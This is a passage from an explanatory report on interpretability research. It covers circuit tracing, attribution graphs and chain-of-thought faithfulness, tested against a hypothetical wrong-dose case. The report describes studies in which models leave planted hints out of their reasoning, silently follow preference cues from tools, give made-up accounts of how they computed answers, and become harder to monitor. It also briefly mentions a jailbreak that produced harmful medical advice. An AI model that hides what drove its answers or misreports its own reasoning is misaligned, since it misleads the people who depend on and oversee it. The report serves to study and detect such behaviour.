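Here *x*ₖ holds the model's numbers for a token at layer *k*, and the table *E*ₖ turns them into feature activations *a*ₖ. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. The tables *D* turn the activations from layer *m* and all earlier layers into *ŷ*ₘ, an estimate of the true MLP output *y*ₘ. Training minimises

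Σ ‖*y*ₘ − *ŷ*ₘ‖² + λ Σ tanh(*c* ‖*d*ᵢ‖ *a*ᵢ)

where *d*ᵢ is everything that feature *i* writes, and λ and *c* are settings the researchers choose. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the second sum roughly counts the active features.

The largest transcoder Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly. If nearly all of them are about Texas, the researcher labels the feature "Texas".

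### Tracing the capital of the state containing Dallas

When Claude 3.5 Haiku receives the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". It might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used circuit tracing to find out. The method has six steps:

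1. Build a replacement model by swapping the MLPs for the transcoder's features. The attention parts stay as they were.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and record how far the transcoder's estimate is from each MLP's true output. Add these differences to the replacement model as fixed error terms.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one. Do the same with the factors the model uses to rescale its numbers. On this one prompt, the replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original.
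4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Prune the result to the parts that matter most, then label the features and group similar ones.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the prediction.

The fourth step is simple because the second and third leave only multiplication and addition between one feature and the next. If *a*ₛ is the activation of an earlier feature and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of its connection to a later feature *t*, the input to *t* is

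*h*ₜ = Σ *a*ₛ *w*ₛₜ + the contributions of the prompt's tokens and the error terms

For the features that make the model write "Austin", the sum might look like this (again with invented numbers, and leaving out the direct contributions of the tokens):

| Source | Activation | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
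| error terms | | | 0.6 |
| total | | | 4.0 |

Half of the input comes from the Texas features, and 15% comes from errors that nobody can interpret. The attribution graph is the network of all these contributions, from the words of the prompt to the output.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To prune them, the software adds up each feature's influence along every path to the output, using the same kind of infinite sum that CAGE uses for sentences. It keeps the features that account for about 80% of the influence and then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and one connection in 500.

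In the pruned graph for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model used both the two-step route and the direct one.

So far this describes only the replacement model. To test it on the original model, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. The Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features instead, the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

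In the most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised the link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California. However, the test doesn't measure how much of the original answer came from memorisation and how much from first identifying Texas, partly because the researchers pushed the features well outside their normal range.

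### How much the method covers

The replacement model matches the original exactly only after researchers add the error terms for a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that without these terms, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They measured this on a small 18-layer research model, not on Claude, and counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku fitted its model less closely, with a reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with about 12% for the small model.

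Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. This figure is their own impression, and they describe it as hard to quantify. The published examples come from the successful quarter, and even in those the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model did. Someone investigating a wrong dose can't choose a prompt that suits the method. If the success rate were the same for real incidents, about three in four investigations would end without a satisfying account.

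Ameisen and colleagues also compared the predicted influence of one feature on another with the effect of switching the first one off. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a decent guide to which features affect which others. But predictions of how the model as a whole would respond to a change got much worse over more layers. The replacement model and the original responded similarly one layer after the change but often differed many layers later, especially in the size of the response.

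These results date from March 2025, when the method was new. The method also takes a lot of computing. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Anthropic announced free software for building attribution graphs of popular open-weight models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The software needs access to a model's weights, so a hospital that rents a closed model can't use it on that model.

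### Where the trace breaks

An error term contributes to later features but has no causes of its own in the graph, so a trace stops when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues give each graph a replacement score, the share of influence that can be followed from the prompt to the output without starting at an error. One of their example graphs scored 0.61, so 39% of the influence came from errors. Errors can account for much more when the prompt is unusual. Claude refused a request for malware written in a scrambled mix of capital and small letters, but almost everything on the scrambled words was error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a problem for investigators because people who try to get around a model's safety training often use strange wording.

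The graph also doesn't show why the model attends to particular words. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally", and the graph shows only that the name came from the earlier "Sally". Studies of smaller models suggest that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because it had marked B as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year.

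The same problem could easily arise in the pharmacist's case. If the model copied 40 from the leaflet, the graph might show a strong connection from the leaflet's "40" to the answer, which would be useful evidence that the figure came from the leaflet and not from training. But if the context also contained a current leaflet with 20 mg, the graph wouldn't explain why the model used the old one. Researchers have since extended attribution graphs to show more of what attention does.

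Pruning leaves things out too. Ameisen and colleagues measured how completely one graph explained its output at different sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can comfortably study a graph pruned to 27 nodes, but the pruning removes a large part of the explanation. Even the unpruned graph shows only active features, although an inactive one can be just as important. For example, Claude has features that make it reply that it can't answer a question. These are active by default, but other features suppress them when the question mentions a famous person. If the assistant gave 40 mg instead of telling the pharmacist to check the formulary, the cause may be that something suppressed these features, and a standard graph would not show them.

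People label the features, and they make mistakes. While studying how Claude adds numbers, Ameisen and colleagues mistook a feature that responded to pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9 for one that stood for sums ending in 5. They could find the mistake because they could test the feature on every two-digit sum, but researchers can't test a feature about refusals or medicines on every relevant input. Features are also often narrower than their labels. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve. They usually group related features by hand to deal with this, but another researcher might group them differently. Retraining the transcoder might also produce different features. Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs among the known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders.

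Testing the graph in the original model catches some of these mistakes, but researchers still have some freedom in how they run the tests and report the results. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried changing the features at several layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, went further in ten experiments on a model that generates images, where people judged pairs of images without knowing which one came from the altered model.

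An attribution graph also applies to only one prompt, because its error terms and attention patterns come from the model's run on that prompt. If the pharmacist rewords her question, the investigator has to build a new graph, which may look quite different. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits (the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour) found with different versions of the same task. The circuits could share few connections, and a circuit found with one version often explained another poorly. So a good trace of one wrong dose may not show how the model handles doses in general.

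Each graph explains a single token, so longer answers take more work to trace. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually understands the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours, not counting the tests. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take at least 500 hours. An investigator would normally trace only the tokens that matter, such as the "40", but if the model wrote out a calculation first, the investigator may have to trace that too.

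### When several circuits explain the same behaviour

Even a trace with none of these gaps might be only one of several explanations that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

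A network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true in more than one way. It can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it can check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accept either. Both methods give the right answer for all four combinations of inputs, so you can't tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

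Looking inside the network also didn't reveal a single explanation for its behaviour. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits, or parts of the network, that could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly without the rest. They also found several valid interpretations of what the neurons in a single circuit were computing. This is called the identifiability problem. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its unknown quantities.

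Interventions like the California swap for the Dallas prompt do not always show which candidate is correct. Méloux and colleagues assumed that certain neurons held an intermediate result, copied the activity of those neurons from a run with one input into a run with another, and checked whether the output changed as it should if the network used the proposed method. Several different methods passed every such test, and a single method could pass in several different places in the network.

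These results weaken the reply but don't defeat it. Each candidate was tested on its own set of supposedly important neurons, so passing didn't rule out a rival with a different set. An investigator could apply a stricter test by looking for an experiment in which two rival circuits predict different outputs. We also don't always need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether replacing the leaflet would have prevented the error. Two circuits that both predict a change to 20 mg are equally useful, even if they differ in the steps in between.

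The pragmatic view is less helpful when people disagree about the steps themselves. If the leaflet's publisher presents a circuit in which the model retrieved the dose from memory, and the developer presents one in which it copied the dose, each side might show that its circuit passes the usual tests. They would have to agree on an experiment to settle the dispute, preferably before either side saw the results. Nobody knows how often such conflicts would arise. Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks, and no one can list every possible circuit in a large language model.

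### Reading graphs automatically

Much of the work in circuit tracing is labelling and grouping features, and several researchers have tried to automate these tasks. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated both for Llama 3.1 8B. They traced the model's own neurons instead of training a transcoder, because earlier work had found that circuits of neurons can be about as compact as circuits of sparse features. A compact circuit can still be hard to interpret, because a single neuron may have several meanings.

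For each neuron, ADAG calculates which words in the prompt activated it and which possible next tokens it made more or less likely. It then groups neurons with similar results. One language model describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and measured behaviour, so a perfect description would score 1.

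On questions about state capitals, ADAG's descriptions predicted what activated a group of neurons about as well as human descriptions did, with average scores of 0.77 and 0.78. They were better at predicting what the group promoted, scoring 0.81 against 0.65. Some of ADAG's descriptions scored much lower than its average. Its description of what activated the "say Austin" group scored 0.44, compared with 0.67 for the human one. Arora and colleagues still had to choose the number of groups by hand. They also applied ADAG to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, that made Llama give harmful medical advice. ADAG found groups of neurons that were responsible for the advice, and the researchers could use these groups to steer the model.

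A high score means that the description fits the group's measured behaviour, but the description will still miss anything important that the graph left out. A second pipeline had an average replacement score of 0.53 on two circuits for capitals, according to its developer's forum post, *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. Almost half of the influence in those graphs therefore came from outside the labelled features.

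Another approach uses the shape of the graph instead of its labels. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that Llama-3 8B had to answer by combining several retrieved passages. For each of three question sets, Guo and colleagues compared the graphs of 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and their influence was spread over more of the text. Incorrect answers tended to depend on a few words through short paths. The researchers used these differences to build an error detector and also tried to prevent errors by adjusting how the model combined the question with the retrieved passages.

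Such a detector could be a useful warning, but it doesn't establish whether an answer is faithful to its sources. Guo and colleagues trained it on answers that another language model had labeled correct or incorrect, and a correct answer may not have relied on the documents at all. An assistant that carefully combined several passages of the old leaflet might produce a graph with the signs of a good answer and still give 40 mg. The correct and incorrect answers were also to different questions, so some of the difference between their graphs may come from how hard the questions were.

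### Models built to be interpretable

All of these methods try to explain a model after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that this is the underlying problem, because ordinary training does not push a model to compute in terms that match an explanation. For example, a researcher may find that a model's numbers contain some information without knowing whether the model uses it. The company Guide Labs therefore trained Steerling-8B, a model in which named concepts are part of the computation. On this view, an explanation can be faithful only if training ties its concepts, their labels and the effects of changing them to the calculation that produces the output.

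To train it, Guide Labs first needed text with labelled concepts. It built a system that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. It also added a layer just before the model's output that expresses the model's internal state as a sum of concepts. In outline, the score of a possible token *y* is

score(*y*) = Σ (strength of concept *k*) × (effect of concept *k* on *y*) + remainder

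The remainder covers whatever the named concepts leave out. The model uses this sum to choose its words, so the contributions add up exactly, and there is no separate replacement model that might work differently. A developer can change the model's behaviour without retraining it by turning a concept up or down.

The result of removing text from the context depends on what replaces it, and Steerling-8B deals with this problem too. It is a diffusion language model, so it learns by filling in randomly masked tokens. An investigator can therefore mask the old leaflet without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

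The concept layer appears to reduce capability only modestly, though all the figures come from Guide Labs. The company trained models of many sizes with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly less efficient, and the loss didn't grow with size. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison can't isolate the effect of making the model interpretable, because the other models also had more training. Nobody has yet shown that the loss stays small in models as large as the leading commercial ones.

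An exact sum can still be a poor explanation. A concept such as "medicine dosage" would probably raise the scores of 40 and 20 by similar amounts, so the difference between their scores might come mostly from the remainder. The concept layer also comes after the main network, which uses billions of weights to calculate the strength of each concept. The sum could show that a concept contributed to "40", but an investigator would still have to trace that concept back through the main network to find out why it was active.

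## Can a model report what caused its own output?

Tracing a single token through a model's circuits can take a trained person hours, and it requires the weights. The pharmacist could much more easily ask the assistant why it wrote 40 mg. It might reply that it took the figure from the leaflet in the hospital's store. That answer is quick to get and easy to understand, but like a citation number, it is predicted text and isn't guaranteed to be true.

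### Three kinds of self-report

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It stays in the context while the model writes the answer, so it can be one of the answer's causes. A faithful chain of thought mentions whatever changed the answer, and its steps help to produce the answer. An investigator can test the steps by editing them. If she changes "the limit is 40 mg" to "the limit is 20 mg" in the reasoning and the model still answers 40 mg, the answer didn't depend on that sentence.

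An explanation requested after an answer cannot have caused that answer. The model has the question and its answer in the context and could write a plausible explanation from those alone, just as another reader could. The explanation is faithful if removing the causes it names would have changed the answer.

A model can also report that it is unsure or has a particular word in mind. Such a report on its internal state is faithful only if that state produced it. If so, changing the state should change the report, even when the conversation stays the same.

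### Planting a hint

The most common test of a chain of thought is to plant a cause and see whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different, wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

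The result is usually called the faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = (switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. In one experiment, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons and didn't mention the pattern.

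Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights and got higher rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Hints written into the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 7,161, or 69.7%. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint:

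| What the hint claimed | How often the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% |
| It is the answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages are inexact because they depend on a judgment about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge. A second procedure, which combined keyword rules with three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two procedures gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Anthropic found. He thinks his more explicit hints, a different judge and possible updates to the model explain the gap.

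Chance can also make a model look unfaithful. Suppose a model changes its answer 9% of the time when asked the same question twice without a hint, and the changes are spread evenly over the other three options. About 3% of its answers would then switch to the hinted option by chance. If 30% of the hinted answers switch in total, the hint didn't cause about one in ten of those switches, and leaving it out of the reasoning was accurate. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so he couldn't separate out these cases.

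Zaman (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, objects to the hint test, arguing that reasoning that leaves out a hint can be incomplete but still faithful. With some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. Allowing the models to write more raised the share that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. Zaman also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer by changing the reasoning, so the written steps may still have led to the answer. Zaman's defence of the reasoning as a partial account is fair, but an investigator usually wants the missing part. If the assistant's reasoning correctly describes how it converted units but leaves out the leaflet, it doesn't help her find the source of the error.

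People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found words referring to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He interprets the gap as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that nobody had asked the models to list their reasons in the answer.

### Cues that come from a tool

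In these experiments, the hint was part of the question. The pharmacist's assistant got the old leaflet from a search. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this makes a difference. They gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The text of the evidence was the same in both places. They then measured how often the answer followed the preference although the reasoning recorded no decision to do so:

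silent following = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half of the answers follow the preference and 60% of those record the decision, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

Silent following was more common with tool results for all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points. In 28 of 30 comparisons, it was also more common when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when it read a summary. An old leaflet that turns up in a search is a cue from a tool, so the reasoning may be least informative in the kind of case the hospital has to investigate. However, the experiment was about preferences, and a model may mention the source of a dose more readily than a user's politics.

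The hospital might instruct the assistant to name the source of everything it uses. Gema and colleagues tried a similar instruction, which narrowed the gap in silent following between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently followed user messages more often.

They also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the conversations and score how likely it was that the answer had followed a preference. It scored an answer that had followed a preference higher than one that hadn't 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by one or two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, but there was no detectable improvement when the preference was in a tool result.

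### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can detect the behaviour they are looking for. It is a lower standard than faithfulness, because the reasoning can leave out a lot and still reveal that behaviour. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, argues that this is the standard safety work needs. It recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. If a model can't do a task without the scratchpad, the important steps have to appear there.

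Emmons and colleagues tested this argument in 2025 on Google's Gemini models, and in 2026 Dhoot extended the test to 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5. A simple hint gave the wrong answer directly. A complex hint required a calculation, for example by giving the answer as letter number (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

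With simple hints, every model silently chose the hinted answer more often than it chose the same answer without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the increase was never more than 5 points, and when models followed such a hint, they usually worked it out openly. But Dhoot points out that the experiment can't show why models rarely followed complex hints. The models may have been unable to decode the hints silently, or less inclined to use them.

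This argument offers the pharmacist little protection, because copying a figure from a leaflet requires no calculation. It should help more when the dose depends on the patient's weight and kidney function, but models can do more and more without writing anything down. In *Think Fast* (2026), the best models could reliably follow a chain of five or six look-ups without written reasoning. Dhoot also found that models differ in how much they need written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply multi-digit numbers without it, but most of the others couldn't.

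Models often decoded complex hints in writing even when they could have done so silently. In Dhoot's tests, models followed such hints without mentioning them in fewer than 30% of cases, for every model and type of puzzle. He suspects that training produced this openness and warns that different training could remove it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

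### Explanations after the answer

A well-known example of a wrong explanation is an addition problem from the circuit-tracing work of Lindsey and colleagues (2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. The attribution graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was in the low nineties, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together, these results gave 95.

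When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. That method does give 95, so someone reading only the explanation would have no reason to doubt it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learnt to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learnt to do addition separately, because training rewarded it for predicting the right number. The assistant could have learnt to explain doses in the same way. Medical texts usually justify a dose by citing a leaflet or a guideline, so "I took it from the leaflet" is a likely reply whether or not the leaflet affected the dose it gave.

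*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) examined how models explain their mistakes. Lee asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to authors aged 17, 28 and 45. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the model what had led to its choices.

A model could give insightful-sounding explanations and still judge poorly. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114, compared with 18 of 96 for Claude Fable 5. But when the prompt didn't mention where the texts came from, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy of the six models (23%, where guessing would give 33%) and the highest average stated confidence (88%).

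The study covered only three texts, in one language and on one topic. Lee counted words in the explanations but didn't test whether the explanations were true, so DeepSeek V4's explanation that stereotypes misled it may well be correct. The model also had the correct ages by the time it gave that explanation, which made a plausible one easy to construct.

One known cause in Lee's data would make a better test. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt said the texts came from "a community-college biology final". A faithful explanation of the extra errors would mention that phrase, but the word counts don't show whether any explanation did.

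### Reports on internal states

To check a model's report on its internal state, researchers need to know what the state was. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created the state himself. He recorded the numbers a model computed internally while processing a particular concept and subtracted its typical numbers for other words. The difference is a direction that represents the concept. He added this direction to the model's internal state during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

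Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 control trials with no injection, it never reported one. In one successful trial, the injected concept was text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought about loudness or shouting. It did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it can't have inferred the concept from its own output.

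With so few false alarms, a positive report is good evidence of an injection, although 100 trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The absence of a report is much weaker evidence that there was none. If half of all conversations contained an injection, 44% of those without a report would contain one. The injected states were also artificial, so the success rate could differ for states that arise naturally.

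Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model what caused its output. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier internal state, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on its internal state as well as the text. But its claim to have intended the word was still false, because Lindsey had chosen it.

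In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a method for finding out which words an internal state makes a model inclined to write, without asking it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, describe how it works. Let *h*_ℓ,t be the model's numbers for token *t* after layer ℓ, and let *L* be the last layer. The lens starts with a table of slopes:

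*J*_ℓ = average of Σ ∂*h*_L,t′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,t

The sum covers the token itself and all later ones, and the average covers a large collection of ordinary text. Each entry shows how strongly a small change in one number at layer ℓ affects one number at the end. If raising the first by 0.1 raises the second by 0.05, the entry is 0.5. Multiplying an internal state by this table estimates what the state contributes to the model's final numbers. The model's usual last step then turns the result into a probability for each token in the vocabulary:

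lens(*h*_ℓ,t) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*_ℓ *h*_ℓ,t))

Here norm rescales the numbers, *W* turns them into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

An investigator could apply the lens while the assistant writes its reasoning. If words such as "leaflet" ranked high inside the model but never appeared in the reasoning, she would have grounds to suspect that the reasoning left something out. She would still need a removal test to show that the leaflet changed the dose. The lens is also only approximate, because it uses slopes averaged over other texts. It shows what a state usually leads the model to write, which may differ from that state's effect in this conversation, and it can describe a state only in single tokens.

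### Comparing the reasoning with the computation

Two methods from 2026 try to detect unfaithful reasoning automatically by looking inside the model. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use circuits. Tracing every token would take too much computing, so they select a few tokens from each sentence of the reasoning. They choose tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. They then trace a small circuit for each sentence and build two graphs with the sentences as nodes. One graph uses the circuits, and the other uses the model's internal numbers for the sentences as written. In simplified form, their score is

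distance = α × (difference in the links between sentences) + (1 − α) × (difference in the sentences themselves)

for the matching of the two graphs that makes the distance smallest. The setting α determines how much the links count. A large distance suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful.

On four sets of questions, this method classified 69% to 78% of the reasoning texts correctly. A language model that judged the reasoning by reading it got 53% to 74% right. Shen and colleagues used only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. A detector trained on one subject often did poorly on another when either subject was mathematics.

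Wang and colleagues instead used the Jacobian lens to find words that distinguished a model's internal states during faithful and unfaithful reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier on how strongly those words were present at each layer and stage. Across five sets of questions, its average accuracy was about 75% for a Qwen model and 74% for a Llama model, counting faithful and unfaithful cases equally. The best alternatives reached 66% and 64%. In faithful reasoning, words connected with the question stayed prominent, and words about checking became stronger towards the end. Unfaithful reasoning moved away from the question early, and words about explaining and reporting became dominant.

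At these rates, roughly one verdict in four is wrong, and a verdict of "unfaithful" doesn't show what the reasoning left out. The labels are also uncertain. All four question sets that Shen and colleagues used, and four of the five that Wang and colleagues used, come from the FaithCoT-Bench collection. Human annotators labeled its reasoning texts as faithful or unfaithful using fixed criteria, such as whether the reasoning seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. They could easily have labeled Claude's account of carrying the one as faithful, because it describes a correct way to add 36 and 59.

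## Can a system find and correct its own errors?

A pharmacist who doubts the 40 mg can ask the assistant to check its answer instead of asking for its reasons. Suppose the assistant had written that the limit is 2 mg per kg, that the patient weighs 60 kg, and that the maximum dose is therefore 140 mg. To correct itself, it has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error in the multiplication, and change 140 to 120. It can fail at any of these steps, and it can also change an answer that was right.

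A correction is intrinsic if the model makes it without external feedback, such as a failed test, a search result or an objection from the user.

### When a second look helps

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

new accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers are right. If revision fixes 30% of the 200 wrong ones, the system gains 60 right answers. If it also breaks 10% of the 800 right ones, it loses 80. Only 780 answers are now right, even though a wrong answer was three times as likely to be fixed as a right one was to be broken. To break even, *b* would have to be

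(1 − *a*)*f* / *a* = 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.8 = 7.5%

The more accurate a system is to begin with, the smaller the share of its correct answers it can break before revision does more harm than good. If *f* is still 30%, the break-even *b* is 30% for a system that starts at 50% accuracy, but only 1.6% for one that starts at 95%. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, points out that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. The hospital might also consider breaking a correct answer worse than failing to fix a wrong one. If it gives each broken answer twice the weight of a fixed one, the break-even *b* in the example falls to 3.75%.

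Repeatedly asking a system to correct its answers doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes that in each round the system corrects a constant share of its wrong answers (*f*) and spoils a constant share of its right ones (*b*). Accuracy then moves towards *f* / (*f* + *b*), which is 75% if *f* is 30% and *b* is 10%. At those rates, a system that starts with 800 right answers out of 1,000 would have 780 after one round and 768 after two, and would keep falling towards 750. A system that started with 600 would climb towards 750. An earlier paper, *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), treats keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones as separate abilities.

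### Why the early gains disappeared

Several early papers reported large gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains depended on access to the correct answers, which a real user wouldn't have. In the tests, models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. Earlier studies had stopped this loop as soon as the model's answer was correct. When the loop stopped this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Without access to the correct answers, its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round.

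The stop signal sets *b* to zero, because the model can't change a right answer. It also gives the model extra guesses. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so picking at random from the untried options for two more rounds would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, almost as high as GPT-3.5's result.

Stronger models also got worse without the signal. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5%, and then to 89.0%, on a sample of school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

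They also found that extra computation and poor first prompts could make self-correction appear to help. When copies of a model debated a problem, nine responses raised accuracy from 76.7% to 83.0%, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In one writing task, the revision instructions were more informative than the original ones. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any revision, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

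*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enabled models to correct themselves on general tasks. Prompting alone could work on unusually favourable tasks, such as those whose answers divide into parts that the model can check separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable external feedback or fine-tuning on large amounts of data.

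Kamoi and colleagues also asked whether the first answer had been a fair attempt. If a system searches the web only when it revises, comparing the revised answer with the first is unfair, because the system could have searched before answering. Running a program to find its mistakes is fair, because the model has to write the program before it can be run.

### What newer studies found

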